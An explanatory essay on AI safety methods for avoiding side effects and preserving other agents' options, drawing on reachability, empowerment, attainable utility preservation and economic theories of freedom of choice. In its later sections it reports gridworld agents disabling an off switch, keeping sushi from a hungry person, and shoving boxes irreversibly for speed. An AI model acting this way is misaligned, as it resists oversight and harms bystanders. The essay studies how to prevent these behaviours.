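# Protecting the future options of people and other agents whose goals are unknown

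## The problem and the basic terms

A robot is making a salad for its owner in a kitchen that several university students share. It has no information about who will come in next or what that person will want to make. The robot can make a good salad and still leave the next student unable to cook, because the fridge is open and the food is spoiling, the last eggs are gone, or the salt is on a shelf that only the robot can reach.

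This is a small example of a general problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. A machine that pursues its own task can take away other people's ability to pursue theirs, even when nobody has told it what those people want. The robot is the *acting agent*, the system whose behaviour somebody is designing. The next student is a *bystander*, someone whom the acting agent affects but does not serve. *Option preservation* means acting so that bystanders can still pursue the goals they could have pursued before. This is difficult because there are many such goals, nobody has listed them, and almost anything the robot does makes at least one of them impossible.

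*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the shared kitchen to illustrate this problem. In its version, the other students each have fixed habits and come in only after the robot has finished. The designer can neither control them nor pay them to cooperate, so all the consideration has to come from the robot.

### Why an objective that names only the task goes wrong

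Suppose the robot loses one point for every step it takes, a common way to encourage speed. Making the salad takes twelve steps, and closing the fridge takes one more. The plan that leaves the fridge open scores −12 and the plan that closes it scores −13, so a robot that maximises its score leaves the fridge open. The objective assigns no value to the condition in which the next student finds the fridge, so saving one point outweighs any amount of spoiled food.

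Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the general form of this argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. They also expected such disruption to be bad on average, because the current state of the environment may reflect what people want, in which case random changes would usually make it worse.

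The obvious fix, adding a separate penalty for each side effect (an open fridge, misplaced salt, peanut residue on the counter), can miss some of them. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) describe several reasons in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. The person who sets the goal may not think of a side effect, or may not know which terms the machine's model contains. The model may also have no term for the side effect; a robot whose model has no entry for allergens cannot take an instruction about them. And untrained users may expect a machine to fill in the gaps with common sense, as a human cook would.

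The demand is older than this literature. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni called for planners (programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal) that would carry out their orders without disturbing people. Their approach relied on explicit safety constraints. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, argued that writing out every constraint is labour-intensive, brittle and unlikely to scale.

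Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which is avoiding harm to others. An agent doesn't need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. For example, a robot might leave the oven warm for a student who is about to bake, a change to the kitchen that nobody minds. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues start from this remark and count a side effect as negative when it impedes the future wellbeing or agency of other agents.

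### States, policies, rewards and values

Most work on the problem describes the world as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment: fridge shut, four eggs left, salt on the low shelf, robot at the sink. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as picking up the salt. Each action leads to a new state, either with certainty or with some probability (an egg on the edge of the counter might roll off one time in ten). A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. For example, a hungry student's policy might be "make an omelette if there are eggs, otherwise leave."

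A *reward* is a number that an agent collects as it moves from state to state. The robot's −1 per step is a reward, and so is the 1 point that a student might get when an omelette reaches the plate. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step before it arrives. With γ = 0.9, an omelette four steps away is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the robot has left the pan dirty and the omelette is six steps away, the omelette is worth about 0.53.

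The sum of discounted rewards from some point on is an agent's *future return*. A *value function* gives the expected future return from each state when the agent follows a particular policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_n$ is the reward that arrives $n$ steps after state $s$. The value of a state depends a good deal on the policy. When the eggs are gone, the state has a value of 0 for a student who leaves. For a student who would walk to the shop and have an omelette after twenty steps, its value is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. By using the last egg, the robot has reduced the value by 0.66 for the first student and by about 0.53 for the second.

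Klassen and colleagues use *side effect* to mean any change in the real world, good or bad, that executing a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Warming the oven is a side effect. Read literally, the definition also covers cracked eggshells when the goal says only "omelette". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, distinguish the eggshells from a vase that a robot knocks over while crossing a room. The robot can avoid breaking the vase by taking a little more time, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs.

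*Reachability* measures whether, or how quickly, a given agent can bring about a given state with its own actions. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_{\pi}(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_{\pi}(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from $x$ to $y$. In other words, it is the value of $x$ to an agent that earns 1 for reaching $y$, earns nothing otherwise, and acts as well as it can. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if the agent can never get there. With γ = 1 speed drops out, and what remains is the best available probability of ever arriving. A finished omelette four steps away has a reachability of 0.66 for the student at the stove. With no eggs and no shop, it has a reachability of 0.

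A *baseline*, or reference state, is the state against which a designer measures a loss of options. Suppose the fridge held six eggs when the robot arrived, a housemate took two during the cooking, and the robot used one. Three eggs are missing compared with the start, but only one is missing compared with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's options without mentioning its goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it keeps a possibility available. They define an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses, which is the most information the actions could carry into the future. This is the maximum, over all ways of choosing the action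 $A$, of $H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the later state and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If a student can bring about any one of $k$ distinct outcomes with certainty, the action settles the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all $k$ outcomes are equally likely, when it equals $\log_2 k$ bits. Eight possible dinners give 3 bits, and if the robot's cooking rules out four of them, 2 bits remain. Actions that lead to the same outcome add nothing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with many equivalent actions and one action that does something else; its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if it had only two actions with different outcomes.

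The measure counts every distinguishable outcome equally, regardless of how much it matters. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. The choice of whether to press it counts as one bit. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface with broad influence over irrelevant details instead of one that lets the person attain every goal they might hold. For example, a lamp with sixteen colours offers 4 bits and a stove that can make eight dinners offers 3, so the lamp scores higher.

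### Three responses to unknown goals

A designer who does not know what the next student wants might have the robot estimate people's goals by watching or asking them. Amodei and colleagues point to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a machine and a person work together towards the person's goals (later authors call it an *assistance game*), though in 2016 they thought practical systems of this kind were still far off. Asking is more direct. Klassen and colleagues describe a planner, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, that asks its users which features of the world are safe to change. In the shared kitchen, however, the next student has not arrived yet, so there may be nobody to watch or ask.

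Another response is to protect many possible goals at once, without deciding which is the real one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The paper's agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete future tasks, with equal weight on every state that could be a goal. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to others, defining negative side effects by how they affect other agents' agency. One of its methods looks for the plan that makes the fewest of those agents' possible goals unreachable.

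The remaining response is to change as little as possible, for instance by choosing the plan that alters the fewest facts about the world. This is attractive because it needs no list of goals and no model of other people. But it does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and the number of changes depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan can be described as either a constant feature of a room or a constant change in it.

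These policies can lead to different choices even when a robot is only making soup. Suppose one recipe uses the last onion and another uses a little rice, oil and lentils, all of which are plentiful. A robot that minimizes the number of changed facts picks the onion recipe, because it changes one fact instead of three. A robot that protects possible goals picks the rice and lentil recipe, because using the last onion would prevent anyone from making onion tart. A robot that infers goals could pick either, depending on whether it believes the next student likes onions.

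Designers can combine these responses. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an agent that estimates another's rewards by imagining itself in the other's position. The paper suggests that consideration for others would probably complement general limits on impact. There is also some evidence that an assistant can know less about a person's goal without being less helpful. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues cite work by Du and colleagues in which an assistant that tried to raise a person's estimated empowerment sometimes outperformed methods that tried to infer the person's goal. They caution that empowerment may respond to features that people have no interest in controlling.

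### Four choices in every proposal

Any proposal for preserving options must specify whose abilities count. A tall robot that puts the salt on the top shelf loses no options itself, because it can fetch the salt again in one step, but a short student may have to find a chair first. The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is based on what the acting agent itself could still do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead consider what others could do, and their kitchen experiments test the difference. The two calculations agree when everyone is alike, but can differ when, for example, one person is shorter or has a peanut allergy.

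A designer also has to decide which possible goals of others to count, and how heavily to weight them. These weights form a *goal distribution*. Suppose students make ten different dishes in this kitchen and only the omelette needs eggs. With equal weights, using the last egg destroys a tenth of what the robot is supposed to protect. If the omelette gets half the weight because half of the students want one, using the last egg destroys half. Equal weights over every possible state also protect states that no one would aim for, such as flour spread evenly across the floor. A shorter list of realistic goals avoids that, but the list can be wrong. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate distribution may lead to behaviour that fails to accommodate others or harms them.

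The loss must also be measured against a baseline. A robot penalized for every egg that has gone missing since it arrived has a reason to stop the housemate from taking hers. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing removes that reason but creates other problems, and "doing nothing" is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping may not be passive at all.

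Finally, the designer has to decide how much of its own task the acting agent should give up. Designers usually control this with an *auxiliary reward*, a term added to the task reward to represent something other than the task. In the open-fridge example, closing the door loses the robot 1 point, and leaving it open lowers the next student's value from 0.66 to 0. If the designer subtracts the student's loss, multiplied by a weight β, from the robot's reward, the robot closes the door only when 0.66β is greater than 1, so β must exceed roughly 1.5. If β is far higher, the robot may refuse to cook at all, because every salad uses up something that somebody could have wanted. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest interpreting such a weight as a budget for how much reward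 the acting agent will sacrifice so that someone else can still act.

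## Ranking sets of options when preferences are unknown

When a robot uses the last egg, it shrinks the set of dishes from which the next student can choose. Economists call such a set an *opportunity set*, or *menu*, and usually judge it by its best item according to the person's current preferences. By that standard, a student who was going to make soup loses nothing when the last egg is gone. A robot that doesn't know what the student wants can't apply that standard. Since the late 1970s, economists have proposed several ways to rank menus without knowing the person's preferences, and these methods differ considerably in the information they require instead.

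### Counting the options

Suppose a menu is a finite, non-empty set of options from which a person will pick exactly one. Write $A \succeq B$ for "menu A offers at least as much freedom of choice as menu B", $\succ$ for "more" and $\sim$ for "the same". Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms, which are conditions that a ranking of menus has to meet. In the version that Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) give in their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, they are:

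- *No choice:* $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for all options $x$ and $y$. A menu with one item leaves the person no choice, so all such menus offer the same freedom.
- *Expansion:* $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$ whenever $x$ and $y$ are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
- *Independence:* $A \succeq B$ if and only if $A \cup \{z\} \succeq B \cup \{z\}$, for any $z$ that is in neither menu. Adding the same new option to both menus never changes which of them offers more.

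Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three. It ranks menus by the number of items on them:

$$A \succeq B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

As an example of the proof, take the menus {omelette, soup} and {salad, toast}, which have no dish in common. The no-choice axiom implies that {soup} ties with {toast} and {omelette} ties with {salad}. Adding an omelette to both sides of the first tie shows that {omelette, soup} ties with {omelette, toast}. Adding toast to both sides of the second shows that {omelette, toast} ties with {salad, toast}. The two original menus therefore tie by transitivity.

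The general proof repeats this step. Suppose all menus of $n$ items tie with each other, and let A and B be two menus of $n+1$ items. If A and B share an item, removing it from both leaves two menus of $n$ items, which tie. By independence, adding the item back preserves the tie, so A and B tie. If A and B share nothing, replacing one item of B with an item of A gives a menu that shares an item with each. This menu ties with both A and B, so A ties with B.

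Now suppose A is larger than B. Let F be a part of A with as many items as B, so that F ties with B. For any item $f$ in F and any leftover item $g$ of A, the expansion axiom gives $\{f,g\} \succ \{f\}$. Adding the rest of F to both sides gives $F \cup \{g\} \succ F$. Repeating this for each leftover item gives $A \succ F$. Since F ties with B, A offers more freedom than B.

The theorem is attractive for a designer who knows nothing about the next student, because it doesn't depend on preferences. It also fits measures that AI researchers developed in a different way. Empowerment, for instance, ranks menus exactly as counting does when a person can bring about each outcome with certainty. Counting doesn't work for infinite menus, such as all the baskets of groceries that a budget allows. Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu later studied rankings of these menus that use measures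 such as volume.

### Two cars and a train

Suppose a commuter owns a blue car and can add either a red car of the same model or a train pass. The no-choice axiom implies that {red car} and {train} offer equal freedom. Independence implies that they remain equal when the blue car is added to both, so {red car, blue car} offers as much freedom as {train, blue car}, which most people would dispute.

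*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) recounts that Pattanaik and Xu themselves pointed out a problem with their ranking, which is that an added option increases freedom even if it does not differ from the existing ones in any relevant way. The independence axiom is the most doubtful part. It treats adding a blue car to a menu that has only a train the same as adding it to one that already has a red car, although the blue car does much more for someone with the first menu.

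In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu responded by adding information about which options are similar, defined without reference to anyone's preferences. Their revised rule sorts a menu into the fewest possible groups of similar options and counts the groups, so two cars count as one group, while a car and a train count as two. The rule treats any two options as either similar or not, so it ignores degrees of similarity. Adding a motorcycle to a menu of cars raises the count by as much as adding a helicopter, if neither is similar to a car.

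There is still a good argument for plain counting when every ordering of the options is equally likely to be the person's own. In that case, how well she can expect to do depends only on the size of the menu. With $N$ possible options and $k$ of them on the menu, the best available one has an average rank of $(N+1)/(k+1)$ in her preferences, with 1 being her favorite. For a student with ten possible dishes, a menu of four gives an average rank of 2.2, and losing any one of the four worsens it to 2.75. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* also draws preferences at random to connect a person's count to the rank of the outcome. It does this for mechanisms, the rules by which a group turns its members' choices into an outcome.

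The two cars violate the assumption behind that argument. Someone who ranks the red car last among all the ways to get to work probably ranks the blue one close to last as well, so the cars' positions in the ranking are not independent. Counting options here therefore relies on an implicit and fairly implausible assumption about preferences.

### Flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, took uncertainty about future preferences as his starting point. A person chooses a menu today and an item from it tomorrow, and she is not sure what she will want tomorrow. Kreps asked when her ranking of menus could come from such uncertainty. For a complete and transitive ranking of the menus that can be made from a finite set of options, he found that two axioms are necessary and sufficient:

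- *Monotonicity:* if $B \subseteq A$, then $A \succeq B$. Extra options never make a menu worse, which excludes people who would rather not have cake in the house.
- *Indifference independence:* if $A \sim A \cup B$, then $A \cup C \sim A \cup B \cup C$. If adding B to A gains nothing, adding B still gains nothing once A has grown.

Under the second axiom, if a person gains nothing from adding coffee to a menu of tea, she also gains nothing from adding it to a menu of tea and cake. She can pick only one item, so if she would never choose coffee over tea, cake should not make coffee worth having.

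When both axioms hold, there are possible tastes $s$, probabilities $p(s)$ and values $u(x,s)$ for each option under each taste, such that

$$A \succeq B \iff \sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x \in A} u(x,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x \in B} u(x,s)$$

A menu is worth the value of its best item under each taste, averaged over the tastes. If someone's ranking of menus meets Kreps's axioms, some set of tastes fits it, so Kreps did not need to assume a list of tastes in advance.

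Suppose the commuter feels like driving on half of her mornings. On those mornings, either car is worth 6 to her and the train is worth 5. On the other half, she wants to read on the way, so either car is worth 0 and the train is worth 8.

| Menu | Number of options | Best item when she wants to drive | Best item when she wants to read | Flexibility value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {red car} | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
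| {train} | 1 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| {red car, blue car} | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| {red car, train} | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| {red car, blue car, train} | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The two cars rank above the train alone if we count options, but below it if we measure flexibility, which is 6.5 for the train and 3 for the two cars. The second car adds nothing under either taste. Adding the red car to the train raises the value from 6.5 to 7 because she would choose the car on some mornings, even though it is worth less than the train on average.

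Counting options is a special case of Kreps's formula. If there are $N$ options and $N$ equally likely tastes, and under each taste a different option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, then a menu of $k$ options is worth $k/N$. A robot that puts equal weight on every outcome as a possible goal also assumes that people want exactly one outcome and place no value on the others.

Sadowski (2013) notes in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard representations of this kind cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about them. For example, the commuter's flexibility values stay the same if she wants to drive on only a fifth of her mornings, provided that on those mornings a car is worth 15 and the train 12.5, and that on the remaining mornings the train is worth 5. An observer therefore can't tell from her choices between menus whether she wants to drive often,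 or rarely but strongly. Sadowski addresses this by letting her choices between menus also depend on objective circumstances, such as the weather. The ambiguity doesn't matter for protecting her options alone, since only the product of probability and value enters the sum. It becomes a problem when a designer wants to reuse the probabilities elsewhere, for example to predict how crowded the train will be.

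### Diversity

A designer may find it easier to list the features that make options different than to list people's tastes. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, developed a measure of this kind with the conservation of species as a leading case. They define the diversity of a set as the total value of all the attributes that at least one member has:

$$v(A) = \sum_{F \,:\, \text{some item in } A \text{ has } F} \lambda_F$$

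where $\lambda_F$ is the value of attribute $F$. An attribute counts once, however many members share it.

Suppose "leaves whenever you like" has a value of 3, "lets you read on the way" has a value of 4, and each colour of car has a value of 0.1. The red car alone scores 3.1. Adding the blue car brings the total to 3.2, and adding the train instead brings it to 7.1. The second car adds only the value of its colour, so this method avoids the all-or-nothing judgement of similarity.

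The formula has the same structure as Kreps's, though it looks quite different. Each attribute corresponds to a taste that assigns 1 to every option with the attribute and 0 to the rest, and the attribute's value takes the place of the taste's probability. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* develops this connection with a single theorem that describes both the expected value of the best item and a multi-attribute account of freedom. A list of attributes is therefore also a list of things that people might want, and someone has to decide which to include, such as reading on the way, and which to leave out, such as the smell of the seats.

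*Preference diversity* (Ammann and Puppe, 2025) applies the method to sets of preference orderings to measure how diverse a group of decision makers is. A robot designer could use something similar to check whether a proposed list of possible users covers a wide range of preferences, since even a long list may contain mostly similar users.

### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen argued that freedom cannot be judged without reference to what people value. Barberà and colleagues quote his example of going home from the office, in which he may either hop on one leg but not walk, or walk but not hop. Each case offers only one option, so the no-choice axiom ranks them equally. Sen found this absurd because he wants to walk, and concluded that effective freedom "cannot be disassociated from our preferences." He also rejected the expansion axiom, since permission to hop adds nothing of substance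 if he is already free to walk.

The same objection applies in the shared kitchen. Counting options gives a robot that leaves the next student only stale bread the same score as one that leaves only fresh soup.

A defender of the no-choice axiom can reply that freedom and benefit are different. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2019) argues that being forced into a good outcome may well be better overall than being forced into a bad one, but neither situation offers any freedom of choice, so the difference in value must come from something else. A designer who accepts this can add benefit to the ranking as a separate term. Barberà and colleagues describe a ranking that compares menus by their best items and uses the number of items only to break ties, another that gives priority to the number, and a third that uses a weighted sum of the two. All three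 work for Sen, who has told us that he wants to walk, but not for a stranger, because identifying the best item requires knowing the person's own ranking.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had given a different answer in 1982, before Sen's objection and Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. They agreed that preferences are relevant, but replaced the agent's own preferences with all those a reasonable person might have in the agent's position. An option is *significant* on a menu if at least one reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else there. Jones and Sugden considered the principles that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. On a menu of walking and hopping, for example, only walking is significant.

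These principles conflict with the no-choice axiom. Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, so {walk, hop} ranks above {hop}. By the no-choice axiom, {hop} ties with {walk}. Adding hopping to {walk} changes nothing, so {walk} ties with {walk, hop}. So {walk, hop} ranks above itself, which is a contradiction. Jones and Sugden proved that this contradiction arises whenever there are two options that all reasonable people rank the same way.

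Which principle to drop depends on why freedom matters. Sugden later argued against the principle about significant options, drawing on John Stuart Mill's idea that choosing develops a person's faculties. Someone choosing among three dishes with different merits has to think about it. If an obviously better dish is added, she doesn't, so the larger menu may offer less of what Mill valued. This argument doesn't apply to a robot that protects options because somebody might need them. For that robot, a menu with only soup is better than a menu with only stale bread, so the no-choice axiom is the one to drop.

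Later rankings differ in which options they count. Suppose the possible dishes are soup, salad and stale bread. Some reasonable people prefer soup to salad, others prefer salad to soup, and everyone puts the bread last. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu characterised a rule that counts only the items that some reasonable person would consider best on the menu. If all three dishes are on the menu, it counts the soup and the salad. James Foster proposed a rule that counts any option, on the menu or not, if every reasonable person would find something on the menu at least as good. If only soup is on the menu, his rule counts the soup and the bread, but not the salad, because some people prefer salad to soup.

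| Menu | Plain count | Items that someone would consider best | Foster's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| {stale bread} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {soup} | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {soup, stale bread} | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {soup, salad} | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| {soup, salad, stale bread} | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Neither revised count rises when stale bread is added to a menu that already has soup. The two rules differ on the one-item menus. Pattanaik and Xu's rule still ranks {soup} and {stale bread} equally, while Foster's ranks {soup} higher. Pattanaik and Xu also characterised a variant that, when comparing two menus, leaves out any item that every reasonable person considers worse than something on the other menu. When this variant compares {soup} with {stale bread}, it doesn't count the bread, so {soup} ranks higher by one item to none, as Sen would want.

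Gustafsson draws a more radical conclusion from a similar conflict. His version needs no principle about adding obviously better options, so Sugden's argument does not apply to it. Suppose reasonable people can disagree about whether to buy insurance or go without, but all of them would prefer free insurance to either. In terms of freedom, being able to choose between buying and going without is then better than being forced to buy. Adding free insurance cannot reduce the value of that freedom, so the menu of three is also better than being forced to buy. But the two inferior options add nothing of value to free insurance, so the menu of three is no better than being forced to take free insurance, which in terms of freedom is no better than being forced to buy. Gustafsson concludes from this contradiction that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. This does not undermine the usual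 case for preserving options, which is instrumental, and he grants that having more options tends to help people get better outcomes.

Every ranking in this group has the weakness that it depends on which preferences count as "reasonable". Barberà and colleagues observe that Jones and Sugden take the set of reasonable preferences as given, and that the person whose freedom is at stake may hold preferences outside it. For example, a student making bread pudding wants the stale bread more than anything else in the kitchen, but a robot that uses any of these counts will throw it away if soup is available. A designer could instead use the preferences that people in the building actually hold, as Barberà and colleagues also suggest, but would then have to find out what those preferences are.

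### Several people and one kitchen

All these rankings assume that we can tell which options a person has. Kaushik Basu noted that this is hard when the outcome depends on several people's actions. If two students share a stove, whether one can cook an omelette at seven depends on whether the other is using the stove then. In 2001, Barberà and colleagues knew of no published work on how to rank a person's freedom in such situations. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* addresses this gap with its version of the counting rule.

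Scarcity also links people's menus, since an egg in one student's omelette is not available for another's. Nicolas Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy studied this case with two axioms: a menu offers more freedom than any smaller menu it contains, and redistributing options among people cannot give everyone more freedom. If all individuals rank menus identically, each option has a numerical weight, and a menu's freedom is the sum of its options' weights. Counting options is the case in which all the weights are equal. But a common ranking is a strong assumption. If one student is allergic to peanuts and another avoids eggs, exchanging the peanut butter for the eggs could give both of them more dishes they can eat.

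A ranking can also depend on why an option is missing. Martin van Hees distinguished what a person is technically able to do from what other people allow. Suppose one student could make ten dishes, but a housemate has locked away the pans needed for four of them. Another student has ingredients for only five dishes, and nobody prevents her from making them. The first student ranks higher by the number of dishes that remain, six to five. The second ranks higher if we count how few dishes are blocked, or compare the share of feasible dishes that remains. For an acting agent, choosing between these measures resembles choosing a baseline, because it determines whether the agent is responsible for missing ingredients or only for the dishes it has made impossible.

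### What each ranking needs to know

| Ranking | Information about preferences | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Best item | The person's own current ordering | None |
| Number of options | None | Which options count as distinct |
| Number of groups | None | Which options are similar |
| Flexibility | Every taste the person might have, with its probability and the value of each option under it | None |
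| Reasonable preferences | The orderings that a reasonable person might hold, without probabilities or strengths | None |
| Diversity | How much each attribute matters | Which options have which attributes |

Counting needs more information about preferences than its entries show, because someone must decide whether soup with a pinch more salt is a new dish, and the natural way to decide is to ask whether anyone would care. Flexibility needs the most information. Kreps could infer the tastes because he started from a person who already ranks menus. A student who has not yet come into the kitchen has given the robot no such ranking, so the designer has to supply the tastes and their weights.

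## Penalties on the agent's own lost abilities

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed several penalties that don't require knowing what other people want. They discourage the agent from losing its own ability to reach many different goals, in the hope that preserving this ability also protects whatever people turn out to want. The designer already knows which actions the agent can take, so the calculation needs no model of anyone else.

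In the form that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, β is the weight on the penalty, and $d$ is a *deviation measure*, a number for how far the current state is from the baseline state $s'$.

### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. If the agent can never get back, this penalty is 1, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent whose task requires one irreversible action then has no reason to avoid a second. *Relative reachability* takes the average loss over all states instead:

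$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

$R$ is reachability as defined earlier, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Only losses count.

A room with two vases has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable while both vases are intact. With γ = 1, the penalty for breaking the first vase is 1/2, because the agent can then reach only two of the four states. The penalty for breaking both is 3/4, because only one state is still reachable.

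Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back but ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent return to the exact starting state, so an agent penalised only for losing its way back took the shortest one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere, and an agent with this penalty took the longer route.

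### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced "reach this state" with arbitrary reward functions. For each auxiliary reward function $R_i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the future return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on does as well as possible by $R_i$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

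$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 to the agent if it waits. Pushing a crate into a corner would leave them worth 10, 2 and 5. The sizes of the changes add up to 5, and dividing by the original total of 20 gives 0.25. With λ = 0.67, the paper's default, the penalty for the push is about 0.17. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, a detour of two extra steps reduces the reward for arriving by less than 1%. The agent therefore goes around, as long as the detour itself changes the values of the auxiliary goals little.

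The experiments used random auxiliary goals, and five were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that when he wrote the paper he had no formal explanation for this.

The penalty also counts gains, to discourage a robot from disabling its off switch. If the robot is about to be shut down, disabling the switch makes it better able to achieve every auxiliary goal than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. In a gridworld built to test this, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people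 would welcome.

### The future-task reward

The 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues adds a bonus for remaining able to do a possible next task:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state $i$, and $V_i^*(s)$ measures how reachable that goal is from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, where $1-\gamma$ represents the chance that the task ends at any given step.

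In one of their gridworlds, the agent collects coins from among boxes. The coins disappear when the agent takes them, so it cannot do the task reversibly. An agent whose only bonus is for being able to return to the start loses it when it takes the first coin, and then pushes boxes against walls to save time. An agent with the future-task reward walks around the boxes, because some possible next tasks involve moving them.

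### How protecting options leads to interference

People also do irreversible things, such as eating. In the sushi gridworld, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's job is to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly with or without taking the dish off the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem using a world with two states, which we can read as "the sushi is uneaten" and "the sushi has been eaten". If the agent does nothing, the person eats. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and let both states be equally likely as the next goal. While the sushi is uneaten, the "uneaten" goal is worth 1 because the agent has already achieved it, and the "eaten" goal is worth 0.9 because it is one step away, so the average is 0.95. Once the person has eaten, "uneaten" is worth 0 and "eaten" is worth 1, so the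 average falls to 0.5. The agent therefore gets more reward by keeping the food from the person, although its task has nothing to do with food. This incentive disappears only if the designer considers "eaten" at least ten times as likely a goal as "uneaten".

Their remedy is to filter out goals that would not have been achievable by default. The agent keeps track of a reference state, the one that a *baseline policy* such as doing nothing would have produced by now. It then imagines two agents pursuing each possible goal, one from the actual state and one from the reference state, and gets credit only when both have arrived. When nothing happens by chance, the credit for a goal is the smaller of the two reachabilities:

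$$V_i^*(s, s') = \min\big(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\big)$$

In the reference state the person has eaten, so the goal "uneaten" is worth 0 whatever the agent does. The goal "eaten" is worth 1 if the agent leaves the dish alone and 0.9 if it takes the dish away. The average over the two goals is now 0.5 for leaving the dish and 0.45 for taking it. The paper proves more generally that, in deterministic worlds, no policy collects more of the filtered reward than the baseline policy does.

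Chance makes this harder. Suppose that one time in ten a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent should let that happen when it would, but keep the vase safe the rest of the time. To do so, it would have to know which case it is in, and Krakovna and colleagues do not see how to give it that knowledge outside a simulator.

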